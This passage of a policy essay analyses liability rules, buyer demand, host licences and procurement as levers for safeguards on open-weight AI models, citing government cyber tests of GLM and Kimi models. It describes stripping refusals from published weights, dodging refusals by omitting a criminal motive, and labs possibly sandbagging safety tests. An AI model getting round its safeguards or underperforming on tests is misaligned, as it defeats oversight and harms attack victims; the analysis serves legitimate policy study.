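| Compulsory insurance | 10% | 90% | $900,000 | $450,000 |
| Both | 60% | 90% | $5.4 million | $2.7 million |

Neither change is enough alone. The developer would pay only 20% of the harm if victims could trace every attack, and only 10% if they collected all their damages but still traced a tenth of the attacks. Courts could instead multiply the damages, but they would have to multiply them by 20 for the developer to pay 40% of the harm, and a developer that cannot pay $1 billion could not pay the resulting $20 billion. Multiplied damages therefore work better for smaller harms.

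A cheap safeguard can pay for itself without any of these changes. A filter that halved the risk would do so if it cost less than $100,000 a year. The computing power for O'Brien and colleagues' filter cost far less than that, though a frontier model would need more, and staff time and lost capability would add to the cost.

How much a developer saves by adding the safeguard also depends on whether liability is strict or based on negligence. Under strict liability, halving the harm halves the developer's bill, which saves $100,000. Under negligence, a developer that adds the safeguard may owe nothing, because it has taken reasonable care, so it could save the full $200,000. It saves that much only if courts don't require proof that the safeguard would have stopped the attack. If they do, a developer without the safeguard pays for only half of the traced attacks, so adding it saves $100,000.

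### Insurers, hosts and deployers

Compulsory insurance makes victims more likely to be able to collect, and it could also reward safeguards directly. With both changes in the table, an insurer would have to charge at least $5.4 million a year for the unprotected model but only $2.7 million for the protected one. The insurer will offer the lower price only if it can check the safeguard and estimate its effect, but nobody has much data on attacks with open-weight models. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have refused to impose some kinds of liability because they doubted that manufacturers could insure against "unknowable risks and hazards".

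Insurers have been cautious as well. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business cover. Nuclear power is one possible model for insuring such risks. Since 1957 American law has combined private insurance with a limit on reactor operators' liability, and operators must now also contribute to a shared fund after an accident too large for one operator's policy.

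A government could also make hosts and deployers (the businesses that build a model into their products) liable. If they had to pay for 40% of the harm in the example, the safeguard would save them a combined $2 million a year. They could then refuse models without it or help pay for it. But this works only for harm done through their products or services. When a criminal runs a private copy, no deployer is involved, and a host has at most supplied the file.

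American hosts such as Hugging Face also have a possible defence. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post, and hosts would probably invoke it for models that users upload. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the law does not address software in general, so it gives developers no obvious protection for their own models.

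### Europe's new directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even without proof that they were careless. It expressly treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. The original text covered products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction moved the date to December 8. Models placed on the market earlier stay under a 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software counted as a product.

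Member states have to write the new rules into national law by December 9. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and twelve others had drafts. Member states generally may not make the rules stricter or looser, which limits any Delaware effect inside the EU.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting such software in an open repository is not enough to make its supplier liable. But supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge, and the directive gives the example of software supplied in exchange for personal data. A university that publishes a model for research is probably exempt. The position of a company that publishes weights to attract cloud customers is less clear. If a business builds exempt software into a commercial product, the business is liable for defects in that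 software and the original developer is not.

For a developer that is covered, the rules on modification matter most:

- The developer can escape by showing that the defect probably arose after release, for example when a stranger removed the refusals.
- The victim can reply that the defect was there from the start, because the refusals were so easy to remove.
- The developer loses its defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, and the directive's definition of control includes authorising or consenting to modifications.
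- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the developer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as the manufacturer of the new version.

An open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model. Under a literal reading of the definition, that permission could count as consent and leave the developer responsible for changes strangers make to its weights. That would be a surprising result, and courts may well read the definition more narrowly to avoid it.

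The directive is also hard to apply to misuse. It treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. Its examples of foreseeable misuse involve an inattentive machine operator and a child, and none involves deliberate harm such as terrorism. If a product is defective, though, a third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so one developer's improved safeguard would not automatically raise the standard for the others.

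A court can help victims with proof by ordering a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These powers help much less when nobody knows which model the attacker used. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or authorised representative, and sometimes a distributor, but there may be none of these in Europe when someone downloads the weights directly from a Chinese site.

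Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. In the opening example, the patient's family could sue, but the hospital could not recover the cost of repairing its systems.

The hospital would have to rely on national negligence law. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in negligence cases. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal fits the pattern of governments being reluctant to tighten a standard, though the new Product Liability Directive did tighten part of the law.

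The debate has since reopened. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new proposal. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Parliament was divided in late October over whether to bring such rules back.

### American statutes and lawsuits

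No federal statute sets general liability rules for AI developers, and state laws do little to address misuse by third parties. The state laws that Ramakrishnan lists deal mostly with chatbots that harm their own users. The transparency laws in California and New York give victims of an attack no new right to sue.

| Measure | Status | Effect on a developer whose open model a stranger misuses |
|---|---|---|
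| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | The developer cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously, but can still dispute causation and foreseeability |
| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | Only the state can enforce it, and a developer is not liable under it for another person's prohibited use |
| AI LEAD Act, a federal bill | Introduced in 2025, still a proposal in mid-2026 | It would let people sue AI developers under product-liability principles |

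The AI LEAD Act would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits. This would make it easier to sue a Chinese laboratory but not to collect damages from it.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont as states that have sought to codify or extend developers' liability for what third parties do with their models. Many of these measures exempt models that took little money or computing power to train.

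The courts have so far dealt with chatbots running on companies' own servers. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* both concern a teenager's suicide. In *Garcia*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot was a product and let the claim proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided it. In *Raine*, OpenAI has answered that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps.

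In two other suits, the victim was not the user. One concerns a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. The other, *St. Clair v. X.AI*, concerns sexualised images of the plaintiff that people made with xAI's Grok. In all of these cases the company ran the model and could keep records. None of the suits Ramakrishnan lists involves a stranger's modified copy of published weights, so the questions about duty and causation remain open for the hospital's patients.

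### Could liability drive open models away?

AI Frontiers argues that uncertain liability hurts open developers most, because they cannot monitor or withdraw their models and because closed companies' practices largely define what counts as reasonable care. Developers might stop publishing weights or keep their models just below a legal threshold. Stanford HAI similarly warned in December 2023 that liability for downstream harm would fall disproportionately on open developers.

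The earlier example shows why this objection is serious. Suppose that easier proof and compulsory insurance make the developer pay for 54% of the harm under strict liability. It will now add the safeguard, but the safeguard and the remaining risk together cost it $4.7 million ($2 million and $2.7 million). If publishing the weights brings in only $4 million a year, the developer will keep them private. A foreign rival beyond the courts' reach pays nothing and can publish an unprotected model, so the safety floor does not rise. Users who would have chosen the domestic model may switch to the rival's.

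There is little direct evidence that fear of liability has led developers to withhold their most capable models. AI Frontiers points to OpenAI, which kept gpt-oss less capable than its best closed models, and to Meta, which suggested in 2025 that it might not publish its most capable ones. Both companies gave safety reasons, not fear of lawsuits. They may also have had unstated reasons, such as liability or the wish to sell access to their best models.

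Ramakrishnan raises a different problem, which also affects closed developers. Testing a model can produce evidence that its developer knew about a danger, which helps victims win in court and can expose the company to punitive damages. A company concerned only with its finances may therefore test less or keep the results to itself. In the two-developer game, liability would raise the private benefit of safeguards but could lower the penalty for looking worse than a rival, because outsiders would learn less about either developer. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks regulation before release is necessary in addition to liability. An article in Lawfare likewise gives tort law a secondary role, mainly filling gaps until there is proper regulation.

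### Safe harbours and narrower liability

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it follows stated practices. In the example, a developer that filtered its data and tested a modified version of its model would spend $2 million on safeguards and owe nothing more, so a release worth $4 million would still go ahead. The developer could then use its test results in its own defence, rather than have opponents use them against it. Public Knowledge (2024) discussed such a safe harbour for open models, based on certification and testing.

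There are precedents outside AI. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against data-breach claims if they reasonably follow a recognised cybersecurity standard. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood, for which legislatures have granted only limited protection from liability. American food donors, for instance, lose that protection if they are grossly negligent.

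If a safe harbour required only trained refusals, it would protect developers in return for a safeguard that anyone can remove. A fixed list of requirements would also soon become outdated, and developers would have little reason to do more than it required. AI Frontiers opposes broad liability but accepts that governments could require developers to have models tested by outsiders before release, share the results with public institutes and document the decision to publish. Those steps could form the core of a safe harbour, with filtering added for the most dangerous subjects.

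Putting more of the duty on domestic deployers would also limit the damage to open developers, and courts can reach those deployers even when the developer is in China. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* argues that developers should answer for training and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. This division seems fair for accidents, because the business that connects a model to a hospital's records decides what the model can do there. It does little about a criminal with a private copy. It could also backfire in the way Laufer and colleagues describe, if developers left all the work to deployers.

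Legislators could also restrict special liability rules to extreme harm. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, covered mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and other severe harms. Such a limit spares developers from lawsuits over everyday misuse and focuses on the harms where durable safeguards matter most. But few developers could pay for a disaster of that size, so the rule would barely change their behaviour unless they also had to carry insurance.

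## Buyers, hosting companies and investors

Courts usually act after somebody has been hurt. Customers can reward a developer much earlier by choosing the model with better safeguards, but they have to want safeguards and be able to tell which models have them. The people who choose open-weight models fall into roughly four groups:

| Who is choosing | What they want | What they can check first |
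|---|---|---|
| Companies building products | Reliable output, low cost, legal cover | Price, licence, results on their own tasks |
| Developers and security researchers | Few refusals | Refusals, within minutes of trying the model |
| People who want no refusals at all | A stripped version, often one that runs at home | The label "uncensored", sometimes an advertised refusal rate |
| Governments buying for themselves | Control over data, a version that stays the same for years | Whatever they write into the contract, including test results |

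None of these buyers, except perhaps governments, can easily check whether a developer filtered its training data. People notice a refusal at once, but someone who never asks about viruses won't notice that a model lacks information about them. Filtering therefore probably drives away fewer users than refusals do, but it also attracts few.

Even cautious companies may not pay for durable safeguards. A bank, for example, worries about what its own chatbot tells customers, and it can prevent much of the trouble with its own filters. It gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from misusing another copy of the same weights.

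### Why people choose open-weight models

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the growth of open-weight models to auditability, ease of modification, privacy, security, control and better performance for the money. "Security" here seems to mean the security of the buyer's own systems. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, also names cost, privacy and control, and adds that many organisations are not addressing the risks. Neither list includes protecting other people from misuse.

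A million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 from Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A company that needs 10 billion output tokens a year would pay $500,000 for Fable and $8,700 for DeepSeek V4. Few buyers will give up that saving for better safeguards. But they might still prefer the safer of two equally cheap open models, and that would be enough to put pressure on open-weight developers.

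OpenRouter gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. In a 2026 snapshot, open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the OpenRouter traffic that Tunguz, a venture capitalist, could identify as open or closed. NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report puts their share at about a third in late 2025. OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily and probably care more about price than most buyers, so these figures may well overstate open models' share of the whole market.

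Researchers also use open models heavily. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44.0% of the 2026 papers using a single model family used an open-weight one, and that Chinese models made up 60.5% of this open-weight use. Lambert and Brand (2026) report in *The ATOM Report* that Chinese models had also overtaken American ones in downloads by August 2025, and led by more than 400 million in March 2026.

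OpenAI tested gpt-oss unusually thoroughly before publishing it, yet the model appears in only 0.7% of papers. This might mean that researchers don't favor models that were tested more thoroughly, but gpt-oss came out only in August 2025, and many researchers may have stayed with models they already knew.

### Demand for models without refusals

Demand for models without safeguards is easier to measure, because people label these models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, though one person or program can download the same model many times.

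*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), using a different search method, counted 3,471 original stripped models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Late in 2025 a free tool made it possible to strip a model with a single command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The account that makes the most compressed copies takes requests from the public and has had roughly 3,000 discussions with users.

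Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 applications built on stripped models. Over a third were general chatbots, while cybersecurity tools and document processing each made up 16%. The team classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or malware, and thought the rest could serve good or bad purposes. An AI model did this sorting and no human checked it, so the 25% is approximate.

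New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up before the new stripping tool appeared, around the time Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, had made stripped models easy to install. Convenience seems to matter more than the number of stripped models available, so small obstacles may put off casual users even if they don't stop a determined criminal.

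Users often have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals, as the Hugging Face investigators did when closed models refused to help them. A developer competing for such users has a reason to weaken refusals but much less reason to drop a filter on, say, biological weapons.

### What a host can screen

A host can screen requests and answers with a filter that someone else built. In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model for this purpose. *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) describes it as letting developers apply their own safety policies. A host can also close the accounts of people who keep trying to get around its rules. These measures protect the host's customers from harmful answers and stop some abusers, but they don't affect anyone who runs the weights privately.

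The larger a model is, the fewer people can run it on their own machines. About 41% of the stripped models and copies that Garcia and colleagues found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for many laptops. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) expect few customers to run it on their own machines. Hosting companies' filters will therefore cover most use of the largest models, at least until computing gets cheaper or someone makes a much smaller version.

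Hosts compete with one another too. When Moonshot published K3's weights, seven hosts already offered the model through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A customer who dislikes one host's filters can easily move to another.

Some hosts use the lack of safeguards as a selling point. Venice.ai, which also offers mainstream models, paid a well-known maker of models with their safeguards removed to produce one from a Mistral model. Venice.ai reports that this model refuses only 2.2% of requests. Garcia and colleagues found 73 copies of it on Hugging Face.

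Sites that only store weights have less control. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had flagged 16.5% of the stripped models under its content policy, marking them as not suitable for all audiences. Deleting more of the originals would do little, because other accounts have already copied many of them. Acting against the three accounts that made 52% of the compressed copies would have a larger effect, but software does much of the copying, and new accounts could probably take over.

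### Kimi K3's licence

Open-weight developers have several ways to earn money, including adapting models for particular customers and running them as a service. With K3, in July 2026, Moonshot added another. The licence for its earlier K2 model had only required large companies to display the model's name. Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* sets out the new terms:

- Anyone may download, modify and republish the model, and companies may use it internally for free.
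- A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3".
- The last two conditions don't apply to use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

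Nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds the $20 million limit, according to Interconnected. Reuters reported in August that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3. At K3's usual price, that is up to $4.50 per million output tokens. Alibaba is seeking similar deals for its own model.

These agreements give Moonshot continuing leverage over hosts, which open-weight developers usually lack. Moonshot could require hosts to filter requests and withdraw permission from any that stopped. The public licence doesn't require filtering. Its only rule on conduct is that users must obey the law, but the private agreements may go further. Moonshot already has a tool for checking hosts' work, which it built after finding that many customer complaints were caused by hosts running its models badly (AI Beat, 2026). It could check their filters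 in much the same way, by sending forbidden requests and looking at the answers.

There is no clear sign that the big cloud companies asked for safeguards. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the unresolved issues included revenue sharing, data access and usage audits. A month earlier, according to Forkast, an evaluation had found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The companies still negotiated, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't care about safety, because they may have planned to add their own filters or already agreed on safety terms.

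Charging hosts also exposes Moonshot to American law. Interconnected explains that courts might treat downloading published weights as receiving information, which the government can't easily forbid, but that the government can block a contract with a Chinese company because it is a business transaction. The licence therefore restores some of the leverage that a government loses when a model is free to download. But the government may use that leverage for purposes other than safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, while officials were accusing it of copying Anthropic's Fable and obtaining Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from copying.

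### Do investors care about safeguards?

Moonshot applied confidentially for a Hong Kong stock listing around the start of September 2026. It hoped to raise $3 billion, and a funding round under way at the time valued it at $50 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The next month it announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The planned listing may have influenced that decision, because a company about to sell shares to the public has good reason to avoid a scandal.

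Moonshot may have had other reasons for limiting Kimi's hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that China had proposed export controls on hacking tools the week before. Moonshot must have filtered the data before or during training, so the published draft probably came too late to be the cause, although the company could have heard about the plans earlier. It also had American threats to consider. Moonshot itself justified the safeguard with a marginal-risk argument, saying it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

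Investors had not obviously punished Moonshot for K3's weak cyber safeguards. They valued the company at over $20 billion in May, over $30 billion in July, and $50 billion in September, after K3's release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* that the company's annual recurring revenue was $300 million in June. The September valuation was about 167 times that figure, which makes sense only if investors expected very fast growth.

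Such investors should worry about anything that could cut Moonshot off from American clouds, including a serious attack that investigators traced to a Kimi model. They have much less reason to worry about harm that nobody can trace, which is the weakness in applying Winter's argument about capital markets to AI. A listing would help by requiring Moonshot to describe its main business risks in public, but it would also increase the pressure to release stronger models quickly.

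### An advance market commitment

A government could pay for safeguards if ordinary buyers won't. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise a fixed sum to any American laboratory that produces a frontier open-weight model meeting objective standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the laboratory. Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars, partly because some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise money for models they give away.

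This arrangement is called an advance market commitment. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. To sell under the scheme, manufacturers had to meet a published specification and satisfy the World Health Organization's quality checks. A similar scheme for AI models would need a tester as trusted as the WHO.

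Suppose the payment is $2 billion and the required safeguards cost $100 million. A laboratory that skips them saves $100 million but loses the payment if the tester notices, so skipping them pays only if the chance of being caught is below 5%. Even a mediocre test would discourage outright cheating. The greater danger is that a laboratory would spend the $100 million on passing the test instead of making the model safer, for example by training it to answer known test questions badly. Testers would have to keep their questions secret and retrain the model to see whether the missing abilities came back.

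Payment on delivery could also finance the unsafe releases the programme was meant to prevent. A laboratory whose model fails the safety test has still paid to train it and may publish it anyway to recover some of the money. The contract should therefore require testing before publication and forbid participants from publishing a model that fails.

The standard would be hard to write. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes protections for open-weight models as immature. A standard could require that restoring a dangerous ability take at least a set amount of training or computing power, and raise that amount as methods improve.

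Even a well-designed programme would not raise the minimum level of safety while equally capable foreign models had weaker safeguards. Hedlin suggests that the United States could share its methods with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Sharing could work for a cheap filter, but Chinese developers would have less reason to adopt a safeguard that made their models worse.

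### Public procurement and the Genesis models

Hedlin also wants government agencies that benefit from running their own models to prefer secure, high-performing American open-weight models over closed ones. Procurement rules can already depend on how a model behaves. In July 2025, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. But a preference for secure models would need to define "secure," because an agency might apply the word to a model that runs on a protected network even though anyone else could download the same weights and use them to plan an attack.

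The US government is already a customer. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer, will supply models to the national laboratories. In August the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for science. The first, Genesis-Science-1, comes from a partnership with the developer Arcee.

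The initiative asks outsiders to contribute data, tests and expertise, and offers them early access and credit in return. Before making a final selection, the department reviews contributions for scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, and technical integration. None of these criteria is specifically about misuse. The department names responsible AI as a principle and wants contributed models to have transparent origins and evaluation procedures developed through the initiative, so it could still add a misuse test to those procedures. But its call for contributions offers no reward for durable safeguards.

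Filtering is also harder for science models. The initiative covers biology, and a filter that removed dangerous virology could make the model less useful to government biologists. The department could give its laboratories a fuller version and publish a filtered one, but training two versions would cost more. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* says each institution using the model must still provide its own permissions, audit logs and other controls. Those controls can't protect the public from someone who downloads the weights outside those institutions.

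Each way of paying for safeguards needs a somewhat different test:

| Arrangement | Test needed before paying or approving |
|---|---|
| Advance market commitment | Outsiders try to restore dangerous abilities before publication, using secret questions and a set budget |
| Procurement preference | The same test on the weights the public will get, not just on the agency's own system |
| Genesis models | A check for dangerous knowledge after each addition of scientific data, then an attempt to modify the finished model |
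| Agreements with hosts | Unannounced test requests, repeated because a host can change its filters at any time |

The developer should not choose or pay the tester. The government's new safety review might have provided independent tests, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, as MacCarthy reported in Tech Policy Press. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026, could run the tests if it got access before release. Published scores would also help private buyers. A bank that would never pay for its own misuse tests could still use them to choose the better of two models.

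## What open-weight developers have done since 2025

If courts, customers and rivals push developers towards stronger safeguards, later releases should have better protection than earlier ones. Seven releases since January 2025 have left enough evidence to compare each with the developer's previous open models:

| Weights published | Model | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | Up | No clear change |
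| April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 | Up | No clear change, and no published assessment against Meta's own framework |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Up | Up: tests of a deliberately retrained version, and less biology data |
| June 2026 | Z.AI's GLM-5.2 | Up | No clear change |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Up | No clear change |
| August 2026 | Z.AI's GLM-5.3 | Up sharply | Up before release: a two-week delay for outside testing |
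| November 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Up sharply | Up: less hacking data in the later stages of training |

Capability rose every time, and safeguards clearly rose three times. The list probably makes developers look a little better than they should, because testers and journalists have less to write about when a release has no new safeguards. For example, the list leaves out Alibaba's many Qwen models.

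### Meta closes its models, then plans to reopen them

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In 2026 the company released Muse Spark as a closed model. According to MacCarthy, it has since said it will publish the weights of version 1.2.

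Meta in effect raised its safeguards when it kept its weights private, because this prevents every kind of misuse that requires a copy. Its plan to publish weights again would lower those safeguards. But safety may have had little to do with either decision. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and Meta spends tens of billions of dollars on AI, so it has good reason to sell access to its best model. Publishing weights again could win back users who had moved to Chinese models.

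Meta's closed period also shows how easily a developer can reverse the safeguard of withholding weights, since a single upload ends it. The closure did not leave the public with fewer strong open models, because Chinese developers kept publishing theirs.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Government testers have tracked open models' hacking ability more closely than anything else about them. In 2025 CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. R1 scored 16.7%. DeepSeek V3.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, both released later that year, scored 40.0%, and gpt-oss scored 49.5%. GPT-5, a closed model, scored 73.5%.

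The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expresses the gap in months. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, testers matched each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, then counted the months between the two release dates. They used two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.
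- In longer simulated attacks on a network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

This produced the estimate of four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had put the gap at six to ten months.

The figures are less precise than they look. Closed models come out every few months, so an open model that scores slightly lower on a test may match an older closed model and appear three months further behind. AISI also treats the network simulations as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. Its testers made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so they probably underestimated them slightly.

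The open-weight models' lower prices narrow the practical gap further. At the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make dozens of attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

In July AISI would not predict whether open models would match the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made that April. By December an open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched it. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulations with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one.

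AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier had broadly held. Because the frontier is moving fast, the models anyone can download still become more dangerous every few months. Defenders have only the months of the gap to repair their systems, while the newest capabilities are limited to closed models whose developers can monitor users and cut them off.

### Two tests of GLM-5.2's refusals

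GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The American government's testers got a more mixed result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of the 30 requests they wrote with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It also held up moderately well against publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits with no stated criminal purpose.

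GLM-5.2 therefore refuses some requests, but its refusals depend on their wording, so a criminal can avoid them by leaving out the motive. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on. The results fairly compare what a criminal would face in each case, but they are a poor measure of how carefully the developers trained their models to refuse, because part of the American advantage came from filters that no open-weight developer can attach to a download.

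### Kimi K3

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In between, the British and American institutes tested it together. Their findings appear in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with some of the scores filled in here from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

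| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for Chrome's V8 engine | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended with the model running any code it liked, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models succeeded six and seven times out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Real targets would usually be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

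The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. They published this finding on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline, and Moonshot released the weights anyway. Moonshot could hardly have changed much in four days. Outside testing before release is useful only if the developer leaves time to act on the results, as Z.AI partly did the following month.

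The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model appears particularly good at adapting publicly known exploits and turning partial access into a complete attack. These skills are worrying in the hands of ordinary criminals, who mostly rely on known, unpatched flaws.

### Did closed models' filters weaken their imitators?

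K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking, and The Decoder offers a possible explanation. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, or training K3 partly on Fable's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's outputs would not include answers to them, and a model trained on those outputs would learn to program well but not to hack well.

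If this is right, one company's safeguard carried over to a rival's open weights without the rival choosing it. Neither the Delaware effect nor the California effect describes this.

There is little evidence for this. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from copying, and a developer that had spent less effort on security tasks would get the same pattern of scores. A proper test would be to train two copies of a model, one on answers from a filtered system and one on answers from the same system with its filters off.

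Even if the hypothesis is true, the protection did not last. Within about three months, Moonshot had trained K3 to solve more than twice as many exploit tasks. Z.AI made a similar gain with GLM-5.3. A developer that can set its own practice tasks and reward a model for solving them does not need to train it on another company's answers.

### Z.AI's two-week delay

On August 14, 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks, saying the model was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that it needed more testing and stronger controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities, and that its skill at exploiting them then grew faster than the company expected.

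Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports the company's own test results. The new model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, it solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, while GLM-5.2 solved 39. Both versions have the same base model, so all of the improvement came from later training.

*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory before Z.AI had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds. The article lists three protections that Z.AI had added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are included when someone downloads the weights.

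*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence while the main model's weights were still delayed. The main weights followed on August 28. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *GLM-5.3* that they came under a different licence and need at least 217 gigabytes, too much for most home computers.

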